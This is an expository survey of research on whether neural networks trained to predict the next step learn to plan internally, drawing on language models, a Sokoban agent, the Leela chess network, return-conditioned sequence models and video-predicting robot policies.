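This could mean that a plan is stabilising or that the list is becoming repetitive. The researchers had the models always write their most likely next token, which makes repetition more likely, and repetitive output is easy to predict. They prompted the models for independent guesses, but the models may not have produced them. Without an intervention, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

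In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. Their first numbers were often too low, and later ones moved towards the true average. When the true average was 10, for example, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When the 64 examples were instead numbers Llama had generated in the earlier run, its first number averaged 9.4.

The theory predicts this improvement, but it wasn't consistent. When the true average was −30, Llama's own examples took it further from the correct value, and for Qwen none of the seven differences was large enough to rule out chance. Yan and colleagues show that a model's early output can be a poor guide to what it writes later, but not that the model rejects a continuation because of where that continuation would lead.

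### Is this the work of next-token training?

Nearly all the language models in these experiments were trained further after next-token prediction, usually to make them follow instructions. Look-ahead could in principle have come from that later training, so the most useful comparisons are with base models, which haven't had it.

Hanna and Ameisen also ran the base versions of their Qwen models on both grammar tasks. On the profession task, base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters wrote "an" slightly more reliably than the instruction-tuned ones. On the task with the dogs, only the tuned models learned to write "is" reliably. The researchers suspect that the training data explains the difference, since descriptions of professions resemble ordinary text, while arithmetic is a focus of instruction tuning.

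Maar and colleagues tested base versions of every model except Qwen3 32B. The base models rhymed less well and scored lower on most measures of planning, but they showed the same effects. The unusual role of the line break also appeared in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. These results are good evidence that next-token training can produce short-range look-ahead without later training, as are the results from the small path-finding networks, some of which were trained only to predict the next token.

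It is less clear whether later training makes models look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it might, if models learn from text they have generated themselves. Under teacher forcing, a wrong article has no later consequences for the model, whereas in reinforcement learning the model would have to continue from its mistake. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Parity in this way. Its upcoming words were easier to decode than Qwen3-32B's, perhaps because its reasoning was shorter and more regular, but a probe still couldn't find the answer until the model had counted the last digit.

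## Do networks with no built-in search learn to look ahead internally?

In ordinary text, it's hard to say what a good plan would be, so researchers have had to rely on special cases such as rhymes and the choice of article. Puzzles and board games are easier to study because each future move is definite and anyone can check whether a line of play works. The best evidence of learned planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and a network that plays chess provides strong evidence of look-ahead.

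Neither network is a pure next-step predictor. The Sokoban network learned by trial and error from reward alone and was never trained to predict what would come next. The chess network, part of the program Leela Chess Zero, learned to predict the next move, but those moves came from a program that searches ahead. It's therefore like the imitator at the fork, if all the walkers in its records had planned their routes.

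### A Sokoban player trained only on reward

A Sokoban player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, gave a network 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, with a small penalty for every step. The network ran its three layers three times before each move and carried its activity over from one move to the next. It had no transition model or search routine. Its layout did suit the game, because it kept a separate set of numbers for each square of the grid and applied the same weights to every square.

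After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. An agent with built-in rollouts solved 84% in the same tests. But a large network that kept no memory between moves solved 96%, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra thinking time. To test the last, they forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, while a recurrent network without the grid layout didn't improve. This suggests the network may have been looking ahead, but as with the recurrent network on the two-step task, its behaviour didn't show what it had learned to compute.

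### Reading the plan off the board

Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design and studied its internals in three stages. They first asked, for every square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. They then trained probes to read the answers from the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square.

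These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well barely helped, which means the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

In the second stage, the researchers watched the arrows change as the network ran. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much like a two-way search. In some levels, the network first drew a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, giving it 15 extra runs through its layers, the decoded plan matched its later moves more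 and more closely.

The third stage tested whether the plan controlled the behaviour. The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction where the long route began. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. The table shows how often this happened, with patterns from untrained probes as a control.

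| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, control | Box's route | Box's route, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plan also changed to the long route, so the intervention seems to have given the network a different plan rather than just disrupting its moves. During training, the network began to benefit from extra thinking time around when probes could first decode the plan well.

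The only evidence that the network evaluates its plans is a set of selected examples. In some, a wall appears or disappears during play and the network redraws its route, which is similar to Tolman's detour test. A count of successes and failures would make this evidence more convincing.

### Pacing to gain time

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues examined another copy of the network on much harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Attempts to change the direction of a push succeeded in about half of cases, a lower rate than on the handmade levels. In the failed cases, the network seemed to avoid pushes that would leave a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

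One explanation is that the network checks where a push leads and rejects it if the result is bad. The researchers suggest that the network may instead have malfunctioned, because they had changed the plan at only one square and the rest of the network's activity still contradicted the change.

The network also sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. The plan is typically worse than usual when a circle starts, and it then improves about 60% faster per step than at other times. Making the network stand still for the first six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network had apparently learned to delay its first irreversible push until its plan was better, although nobody had rewarded it for taking extra time to plan.

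The extra time mainly prevents premature pushes. In levels that the network could solve only with six steps of waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them, which could block the others.

### How the network builds a route

The later study by Taufeeque and colleagues explains much of this at the level of individual weights. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and the researchers could work out what most of them mean. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers call these path channels. Some hold moves that are due soon and others hold moves for much later, so the network can plan for one box to go down through a square and another to be pushed right across it afterward.

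To test whether these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what the channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing this in all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

Suppose a box has to go two squares right and then two squares down. The box first activates "right" on its own square. A box pushed right lands one square further on, so the weights between the channels also activate "right" on that next square. Weaker connections activate "down" there, so the route tends to continue straight and turn only when it has to. Other weights extend the route backward from the target until the two halves meet.

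Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same connections that extend a route carry this negative activity back along it, which erases the last few moves and lets another route emerge. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections that cause this suppression left both routes active.

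The weights encode where a box ends up after each push, so they contain part of a transition model. The network learned this from reward alone. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

The activity in the path channels also works a little like a stored value, because it carries positive and negative information along a route and helps determine which route the network chooses. But it doesn't measure a route's length, even though the network lost points for every step in training. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect the box to the target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. So the network evaluates whether a route works, and its preference for short routes is a by-product of how it builds them.

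Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers make it work on a larger board. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its routes faded out on much larger ones. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network could solve a 40×40 level.

### A later move inside a chess network

Leela normally combines a network with tree search. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the network alone. In a single pass, the network gives a probability to every legal move in a position. It is a transformer with 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a move at the squares involved.

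The researchers needed positions in which look-ahead was likely, so from 900,000 chess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its internal representation of h4, where the third move lands, should affect its choice.

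The researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, choosing changes that affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, copying them at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, copying them at the most sensitive of the other squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

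One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing this link typically did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece can move. In the example, Leela could use these heads to compute what a rook on h4 would attack. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the best sign that Leela computes some consequences of the later move, as well as representing it.

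Finally, a probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The accuracy is high partly because the puzzles were chosen to have one clear best line that Leela had already found. The puzzles were also unusual in that the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments show that Leela can look ahead, but they don't measure how often it does so in an ordinary game.

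### Does Leela consider other lines?

Cruz extended these methods and found that the chess network Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the features behind individual moves in a newer Leela network. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen capture. The researchers attributed this low probability to features that gave too much weight to defence.

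They found that, across positions, the features supporting different candidate moves formed largely separate, parallel pathways. This is consistent with a network that assesses several moves at once. But the network's design encourages this separation, because the output layer scores each move from just two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. Any network of this kind also compares its candidate first moves at the end, when it turns the scores into probabilities. Showing that Leela compares lines of play would require evidence that each move's score depends on where that particular move leads.

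### Finding the right move and then dropping it

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a failure in Leela, the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The researchers applied Leela's output step to the activity in each layer to see which move the network would output if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer gave the winning move, but the final output was a different move. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using nearly the same filters as before.

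To test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions and the earlier layer had found the right move by chance, the researchers repeated the patching, attention and probe experiments. They got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe, for example, reached 79% on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. So the network still represented the winning line, and that line still raised the probability of the right first move, though not by enough for the network to choose it.

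The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. The researchers measured how much each layer's preferred moves improved factors such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. They then reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's thirteenth layer, which recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

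Even with a push that strong, Leela did better on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. It solved 519 that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved, which raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. But puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than normal games do, so playing cautiously is probably better most of the time. The final layer does make the network stronger overall.

### Learning from a planner's choices

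It is harder to say where Leela's look-ahead came from because the network was trained on the results of a search. An earlier version of the program played the training games, choosing its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends promising lines and counts how often it tries each first move. The network learned to predict each move's share of those tries. If 600 of a search's 800 tries begin with one move, the target for that move is 75%.

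AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, was trained the same way. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes this training as teaching a fast network to match the output of a slow search program. The training compresses the results of planning into a network that answers in one pass. Leela, like the imitator at the fork, might have learned to copy the planner's moves without looking ahead itself.

The experiments suggest that the network learned part of the search process. Its training targets contained the search's preferences among first moves but none of the lines the search had explored, so the network was never explicitly trained to represent the third move. It apparently learned to do so because this helped it predict those preferences, much as the crossed mazes would lead an imitator to trace routes. The experiments don't settle whether a network trained only on ordinary human games would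 develop the same look-ahead, because the moves in those games depend less reliably on what happens later.

The training targets don't explain the forgotten puzzles either. When the researchers ran the search used in training on those positions, an average of 93.1% of its tries went to the correct move. Training on these positions would have favoured the right answer, so the caution must have carried over from other positions.

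### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a chess engine's search can be compressed into a network's predictions. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave about 15 billion values. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these values. To play, they ran the network on each legal move and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

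The largest network was rated 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. The table compares it with other systems, using ratings from games they played against one another.

| System | Searches while playing? | Rating | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
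| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used to label the data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network can't have achieved these results by memorisation, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But strong play in new positions doesn't show that it looks ahead. It works like the value agent at the fork, on an enormous scale, and it might compute a move's value by following a line of play, as Leela sometimes does, or by combining many patterns on the current board. Jenner and colleagues note that the network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, and so might also have learned to look ahead. Only experiments on its activations could determine whether it has.

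Search still makes play much stronger. It raised Leela's rating by 566 points, and the largest transformer remained 412 points below the engine it learned from.

### A network that represents each future step

The theory of prefrontal planning mentioned earlier is closer to next-step prediction. In this theory, separate groups of neurons represent where an animal will be after one step, two steps and so on. The connections between neighbouring groups match the layout of the environment, so the groups settle together on a connected path that collects as much reward as possible.

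The neuroscientists who proposed the theory first built such a network by hand. They then trained ordinary recurrent networks of 800 units to see whether the same solution would emerge. The networks had to move through a maze of 16 squares for six steps. Each square had a different random reward at each step, so a square worth visiting now might be worth avoiding two steps later. A successor representation can't handle this well, because it records how often the agent will visit a square but not when.

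Each network received all the future rewards as input only during a short planning period, before it had to move. Training compared only its next action with the best one. The network was therefore trained to imitate a perfect planner, and its targets did not include the squares it would visit later.

The researchers could decode the network's position at each future step from its activity before it moved. They also found a map of the maze in its weights. The connections between the groups for consecutive steps correlated at 0.91 with the actual maze's layout, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. Since the network received no rewards while moving, it may have represented its future path just to remember what to do. But a version that could see the rewards throughout learned much the same representation.

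In another test, the maze had two good paths and the network settled on the better one. A weak push towards a square on the other path changed nothing. A strong push made the network represent the whole of the other path, including steps the researchers hadn't directly altered. When the push ended, the network went back to representing the better path. This is good evidence that the steps form a single plan, though the test measured the represented path, not the network's movements.

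Networks trained on simpler tasks, with one fixed or moving goal per trial, didn't reliably learn to represent future steps. They also failed on the harder task. Training penalised large weights and high activity, so the networks learned methods that needed less of both whenever those methods were good enough. As with the walkers' records, the same kind of one-step target produced look-ahead only when there was no easier way to get the step right.

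When the walls changed from trial to trial, networks could still learn to plan nearly as well. They seem to represent possible moves between squares, and input showing a wall suppresses the moves the wall blocks. Such a network can handle a detour immediately, without changing its weights.

### Which of these networks plan?

The table applies the three definitions used earlier to the four cases.

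| Network | Uses an explicit model to choose | Forms plans, evaluates them, acts on them | Represents a later step and prepares for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban agent | No, but its weights contain part of one | Yes | Yes |
| Leela's policy network | No | Arguable, in some positions | Yes, by way of the board |
| Value network trained on Stockfish | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| Prefrontal network | No separate model, but its weights contain a map | Probably | Yes |

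The case for planning is strongest for the Sokoban agent. Its routes are sequences of future actions, it can replace a blocked route with another, and changing the route changes what it does. It also comes close to search in the stricter sense, since competing routes suppress one another. It may not pick the best route, though, because it has no general measure of how good a route is.

The prefrontal network settles on whichever path collects more reward, and the rewards are new on every trial, so its choice must depend on where its actions lead. The evidence that it looks ahead is slightly weaker because the push that switched its path tested its representation. It also planned over only six steps, in mazes of 16 squares.

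Leela meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions if their forward condition allows effects that pass through the board, as it had to for tree search. It's harder to say whether Leela evaluates its plans. The patching experiment replaced information at the third move's landing square with information from a position where the first move was no longer best, and Leela became much less likely to play the first move. A system that had detected that its plan no longer worked would react this way, but so would one that had lost information it needed, and the experiments so far can't fully separate the two.

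## How does a sequence predictor become an agent that pursues outcomes?

The Sokoban agent learned from reward, and Leela's network learned from a search program designed to win. A pure next-step predictor is trained only to predict what comes next. If it is trained on beginners' games, it gives a blunder a high probability whenever a beginner would probably blunder. To make it pursue an outcome, people have to choose its training data or its prompt, and then use its predictions to choose actions.

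The simplest way to make a sequence predictor pursue an outcome is to train it only on the behavior of people who already pursue that outcome. Another is to have it predict what people did in the cases where the outcome followed. Both methods can fail even if every prediction is accurate, because other people's actions carry information that the predictor's own actions don't.

### Copying purposeful people

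A network that learns to predict a skilled driver's actions can copy her foresight without representing any consequences. But its training records mostly show situations that a good driver gets into, so if the network drifts slightly off course, it has fewer examples to go by and its next error is likely to be larger. If each step increased the deviation by 10%, an error of one centimetre would grow to over a metre in 50 steps.

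According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), researchers have known about compounding errors since the first work on imitation learning in 1988. How fast the errors grow depends on the kind of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the damage grows at most as a power of the number of steps when actions are discrete tokens, but can grow exponentially when they are continuous, like steering angles, even in systems that look easy to control. In its experiments, having the policy commit to four or eight actions at a time, a technique called action chunking, helped. Training data that covers a wide enough range of situations can also prevent the problem.

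None of these remedies gives the network a goal. If the records mix good and bad drivers, it will imitate the mixture.

### Asking for an outcome

Reinforcement learning researchers call the total reward from some point onwards the return. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) puts this number into the sequence. Each step of a recorded episode becomes three elements: the return from that step on, the state, and the action. The network learns to predict the action from everything before it. During training, the researchers can calculate the return because the episode is already over. When the network acts, they supply the return they want, and after each step they subtract the reward the network just earned.

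By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained network of this kind would choose actions with these probabilities:

P(action | history, outcome) = P(action | history) × P(outcome | history, action) / P(outcome | history)

The first factor is how often people took the action in that situation. The second is how often the outcome followed when they did. The denominator is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

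Suppose that at the fork, half the walkers wandered left to the food and half right to the wall. Given "food" as the outcome, the formula makes the probability of going left 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1, so the network heads for the food even though none of the recorded walkers were looking for it. Similarly, Chen and colleagues trained a network only on random walks through a graph, and it produced shortest paths when they asked for the highest returns.

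On standard tests with simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, a strong value-learning method 63.9, and plain imitation 46.4. But Chen and colleagues found that with plentiful data, imitating only the most successful episodes often worked about as well as the Decision Transformer, so much of the gain may come from picking out good examples.

### Why asking for 10 selects the gamble

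Suppose the records come from people who chose a safe action half the time and a gamble the other half. The safe action always pays 5. The gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If a designer asks for 10, the formula gives:

P(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The network always gambles and earns 1 on average, when it could have earned 5 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the network correctly predicts that everyone who got 10 had gambled. The designer asked it which action the winners had taken, instead of which action pays best on average.

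Here, a target of 5 would fix the problem, but a modest target isn't always enough. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while one of the gambles sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. With a target of 1, a network trained on people's random choices takes that gamble a third of the time.

Sometimes no target return makes the network reliably choose the best action. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice where the only possible returns are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose one action wins 90% of the time but people chose it only 10% of the time, while the other wins 10% of the time and people chose it 90% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the wins, so a network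 given a target return of 1 picks the better action only half the time and wins 50% of its games instead of 90%.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that outcome conditioning comes close to its target under three conditions:

- From every starting state, people in the records reached the target return with at least some probability α.
- The world is nearly deterministic, so that an action has something other than its usual result with probability at most ε.
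- The target falls at each step by exactly the reward received.

If the task has H steps and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². For a task of ten steps with α at 0.1 and ε at 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With ε at 0.01, the bound is 12, which exceeds the maximum return, so it guarantees nothing. These figures assume unlimited data.

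Meeting the first condition can take a very large amount of data, even when the outcomes of actions aren't random. In one of their examples, a good return requires people to repeat an action they choose only one time in ten. In a task of 20 steps, fewer than one record in ten billion would show the whole sequence, whereas a value learner needs to have seen only the individual steps.

### Joining parts of different records

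Value learners can also combine parts of different recorded routes. Suppose some walkers went from A to B and took an exit with a reward of 0, while others went from A to E and got a reward of 3. Another group went from C to B and took an exit with a reward of 10. The best route from A is through B to the exit with a reward of 10, but no walker took it. A value learner that values B by its best exit will pass that value back to A and find the route. A network conditioned on returns has no training example of a return of 10 from A, and if it is conditioned on a return of 3, it goes to E.

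Researchers call this joining of records "stitching." Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that outcome conditioning can't do it in general, even with infinite data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this inability the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Many fixes therefore reintroduce learned values, as *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does by adding them to the sequence model.

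Paster and colleagues addressed luck instead. Their method, ESPER, sorts records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict how chance events turn out. It then replaces each record's return with its group's average. In the example with the gamble, the lucky and unlucky gambles would share a group with an average of 1, and the safe choices would form another with an average of 5, so nobody could ask for 10 any more. The table shows results on three tasks involving chance, where 1 is the best possible average.

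| Task | Decision Transformer | Value learning | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

A more recent fix, used for the robot policy in *π∗0.6* (2025), conditions the policy on whether an action was better than expected. *ExToken* (2026) describes the method as learning values from recorded attempts, using them to estimate each action's advantage, and then training the policy to predict actions given that estimate. In the gambling example, people earned 3 on average, so the safe action's advantage is +2 and the gamble's is −2. Asking the policy for a good action therefore selects the safe one. This works only if the estimate averages over luck, because a single winning gamble, judged by its own result, would get an advantage of +7.

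None of these repairs requires a search over futures. They change what the network learns to associate with success.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) identified a different problem, which affects imitation as well as outcome conditioning. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert has been told where the prize is and opens the right box every time. A network learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert had been told.

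The network's predictions about the expert are correct. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens a box, it predicts a prize. If the network opens a box itself, it still predicts a prize because it treats its own guess as an informed expert's choice, but its chance of finding the prize is only one half.

If θ is the prize's location and a is the choice, the network uses P(θ | a), which is 1 for the chosen box. It should use P(θ | do(a)), which is still one half. The "do" marks an intervention, meaning the action came from outside the process that normally links it to θ. An agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but its choice of action is not evidence about the hidden facts.

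The mistake gets worse over several steps. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a network that has learned from this expert happens to pull lever 3 first, and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability that lever 3 is best becomes:

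(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

The probability was 0.2 before the pull, so a loss has made the network more confident in the lever. If the network leaves out the 0.6 and the 0.1, which describe the expert's choices, the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08. In three simulated runs of 20 pulls, the version that mistakenly included them settled on a wrong lever twice. The version that treated its pulls as interventions ended up mostly on the best lever in all three.

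The remedy is to change the training so that the network acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at that point. The network is scored on how well it predicted the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the action the network took. It therefore learns what to do after choices based on its own guesses. An older algorithm called DAgger also asks an expert for advice in situations the learner has reached, but its purpose is to stop errors from compounding. A learner that copied the expert perfectly would avoid compounding errors but would still have the delusion.

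Recorded data alone doesn't allow this training. If the network opens box 1 and the expert in the record opened box 2, the record doesn't show what would have happened after opening box 1. Ortega and colleagues leave this case open, but note that the problem disappears if the network can see everything the expert relied on, and shrinks if its observations reveal most of it.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues show in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that an expert isn't always necessary. The network can instead act, observe the results and retrain on them, which breaks the false link between its choices and the hidden facts. In their example of this false link, a language model guesses who wrote a research paper and then treats the name in its own text as evidence that the guess was right.

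### Expecting worse play than one's own

The same work describes a related failure, in which the hidden fact is how well the agent will play later. A player makes three choices, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The best first choice is therefore a diamond.

Suppose a network learned from players who chose at random. A quarter of those who started with a diamond won, compared with half of those who started with a heart. When asked to win, the network therefore starts with a diamond a third of the time. When it does, it always plays the other two diamonds. Its first choice reflects the random players' later mistakes, even though the network wouldn't make those mistakes itself.

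Retraining the model on its own games gradually fixes this. In an ideal version of the game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, because each round doubles the odds. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining converges on the policy most likely to achieve whatever the designer counts as success. They suggest that this may be one reason why training language models on their own outputs makes them more capable. But if success in the earlier example means getting 10, retraining will never stop the model from gambling.

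### Subgoals inside an action predictor

A network that has to predict people who pursue hidden goals should benefit from working out those goals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for this in networks trained on records of agents visiting coloured places in a set order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The records contained no rewards or descriptions of the goals. Training scored the networks mainly on predicting the next action.

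In the grid version, probes could decode the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations, and they became more accurate as the agent's movements revealed more about it. This shows that the network infers another agent's goal, which is not yet the same as having its own.

The researchers then froze the network and trained a small controller for each subgoal. Each controller made a linear change to the activations halfway through the network. Switching on the controller for "blue" made the network go to the blue place, step by step. By switching controllers in the right order, the researchers got the network to complete longer tasks with combinations of subgoals it had not been trained on.

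These controllers needed subgoal labels. In a further experiment, a second network learned to produce controllers without labels, though it could see the whole recorded sequence during training. It switched between controllers almost exactly when the subgoal changed. This match disappeared when the researchers trained both networks together instead of freezing the first, which suggests that earlier next-action training had put the subgoals in a usable form.

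Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the longer tasks, which gave a single reward at the end. Random variations of individual actions succeeded about once in a million attempts. When Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose among controllers instead, it learned to solve most of the tasks.

The final agent still has no planner, since nothing in it generates or compares possible futures, though its goal came from reward and the designers added the parts that select subgoals. Next-action prediction supplied useful skills that last many steps, but the original network couldn't combine them in new ways on its own.

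### A rollout without a search

In *Beyond Action Prediction*, Du, Du and colleagues (2026) use another form of outcome conditioning, in which the agent's goal is an image. They train an inverse model to predict the next action from the current view and a goal view. In training, any later moment in a recording can serve as the goal. They also train a transition model that works on compressed images.

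The agent uses the inverse model to propose an action and the transition model to predict the result, then repeats this from the predicted result. After planning five steps this way, it carries them out, looks again and makes a new plan. Across four simulated tasks at four levels of difficulty, the agent succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the best alternative. It planned between 1.9 and 16.5 times as fast as a system that searches over action sequences.

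Du and colleagues call this search-free planning. It brings back a rollout but not a planner in the sense used here, because the agent produces only one future and never evaluates it. The first action depends only on the current view and the goal, so the rollout can't influence it. The rollout influences the next four actions by standing in for views the agent hasn't had yet.

### Robots that predict video along with their actions

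Many recent robot policies start from networks trained to generate video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes four ways to connect video to action. The policy can generate a future video and work out the actions from it, use the video network's internal activations, generate video and actions together, or predict video only during training.

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that robot policies that generate video typically take 0.3 to 1.2 seconds for each batch of actions, compared with 0.06 to 0.2 seconds for policies that act directly. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast-WAM* that a robot model could skip generating video when acting and do just as well on a standard set of two-armed tasks, provided it had learned to predict video in training.

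But Zhou, Ni and colleagues found that this holds only under familiar conditions (*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, 2026). They compared two versions of the same model on simulated tasks.

| Test | Generates future video | Skips it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
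| New tasks, seen only in videos without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

Video models normally start from random noise and clean it up over several passes. When Zhou and colleagues stopped after the first pass, while the future frames were still pure noise, the robot kept nearly all of the benefit. They then trained a version to use a single pass, which took 75 milliseconds per batch instead of 287 and performed better under changed conditions (79.5%). *iWAM* (2026) also conditions its actions on a single pass.

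The policy apparently needs the activations the network forms as it prepares to generate a future, but not the finished pictures. Those activations might represent later steps, in which case the policy would be looking ahead, but the experiments don't establish what they contain. Either way, the policy doesn't compare futures, so the system still has no planner.

*Cosmos Policy* is an exception because its designers built in a planner. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the model predicts actions, future observations and values, and can use these predictions to evaluate candidate actions before choosing one. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) also reports results with the planner switched off, so the same network can act as a direct policy or as part of a planning system.

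### Agents trained to imagine

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a single model, Agima, that compares possible futures in its own output. It proposes an action, draws a picture of the expected result, and continues from that picture as if it were real. The researchers first trained it on worked examples. In some, the agent imagined a single sequence of actions. In others, it tried an alternative move and rejected it, or imagined two complete plans before choosing one.

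With single sequences only, a model trained on Sokoban levels with two boxes solved 40% of levels with four boxes, although it saw the real board only once every five moves. A version trained to output actions without pictures solved 2%. When the researchers replaced the imagined pictures with blank ones, success fell to 1%, so the model does use the pictures it draws. As in the work of Du and colleagues, though, these pictures mainly make up for missing observations.

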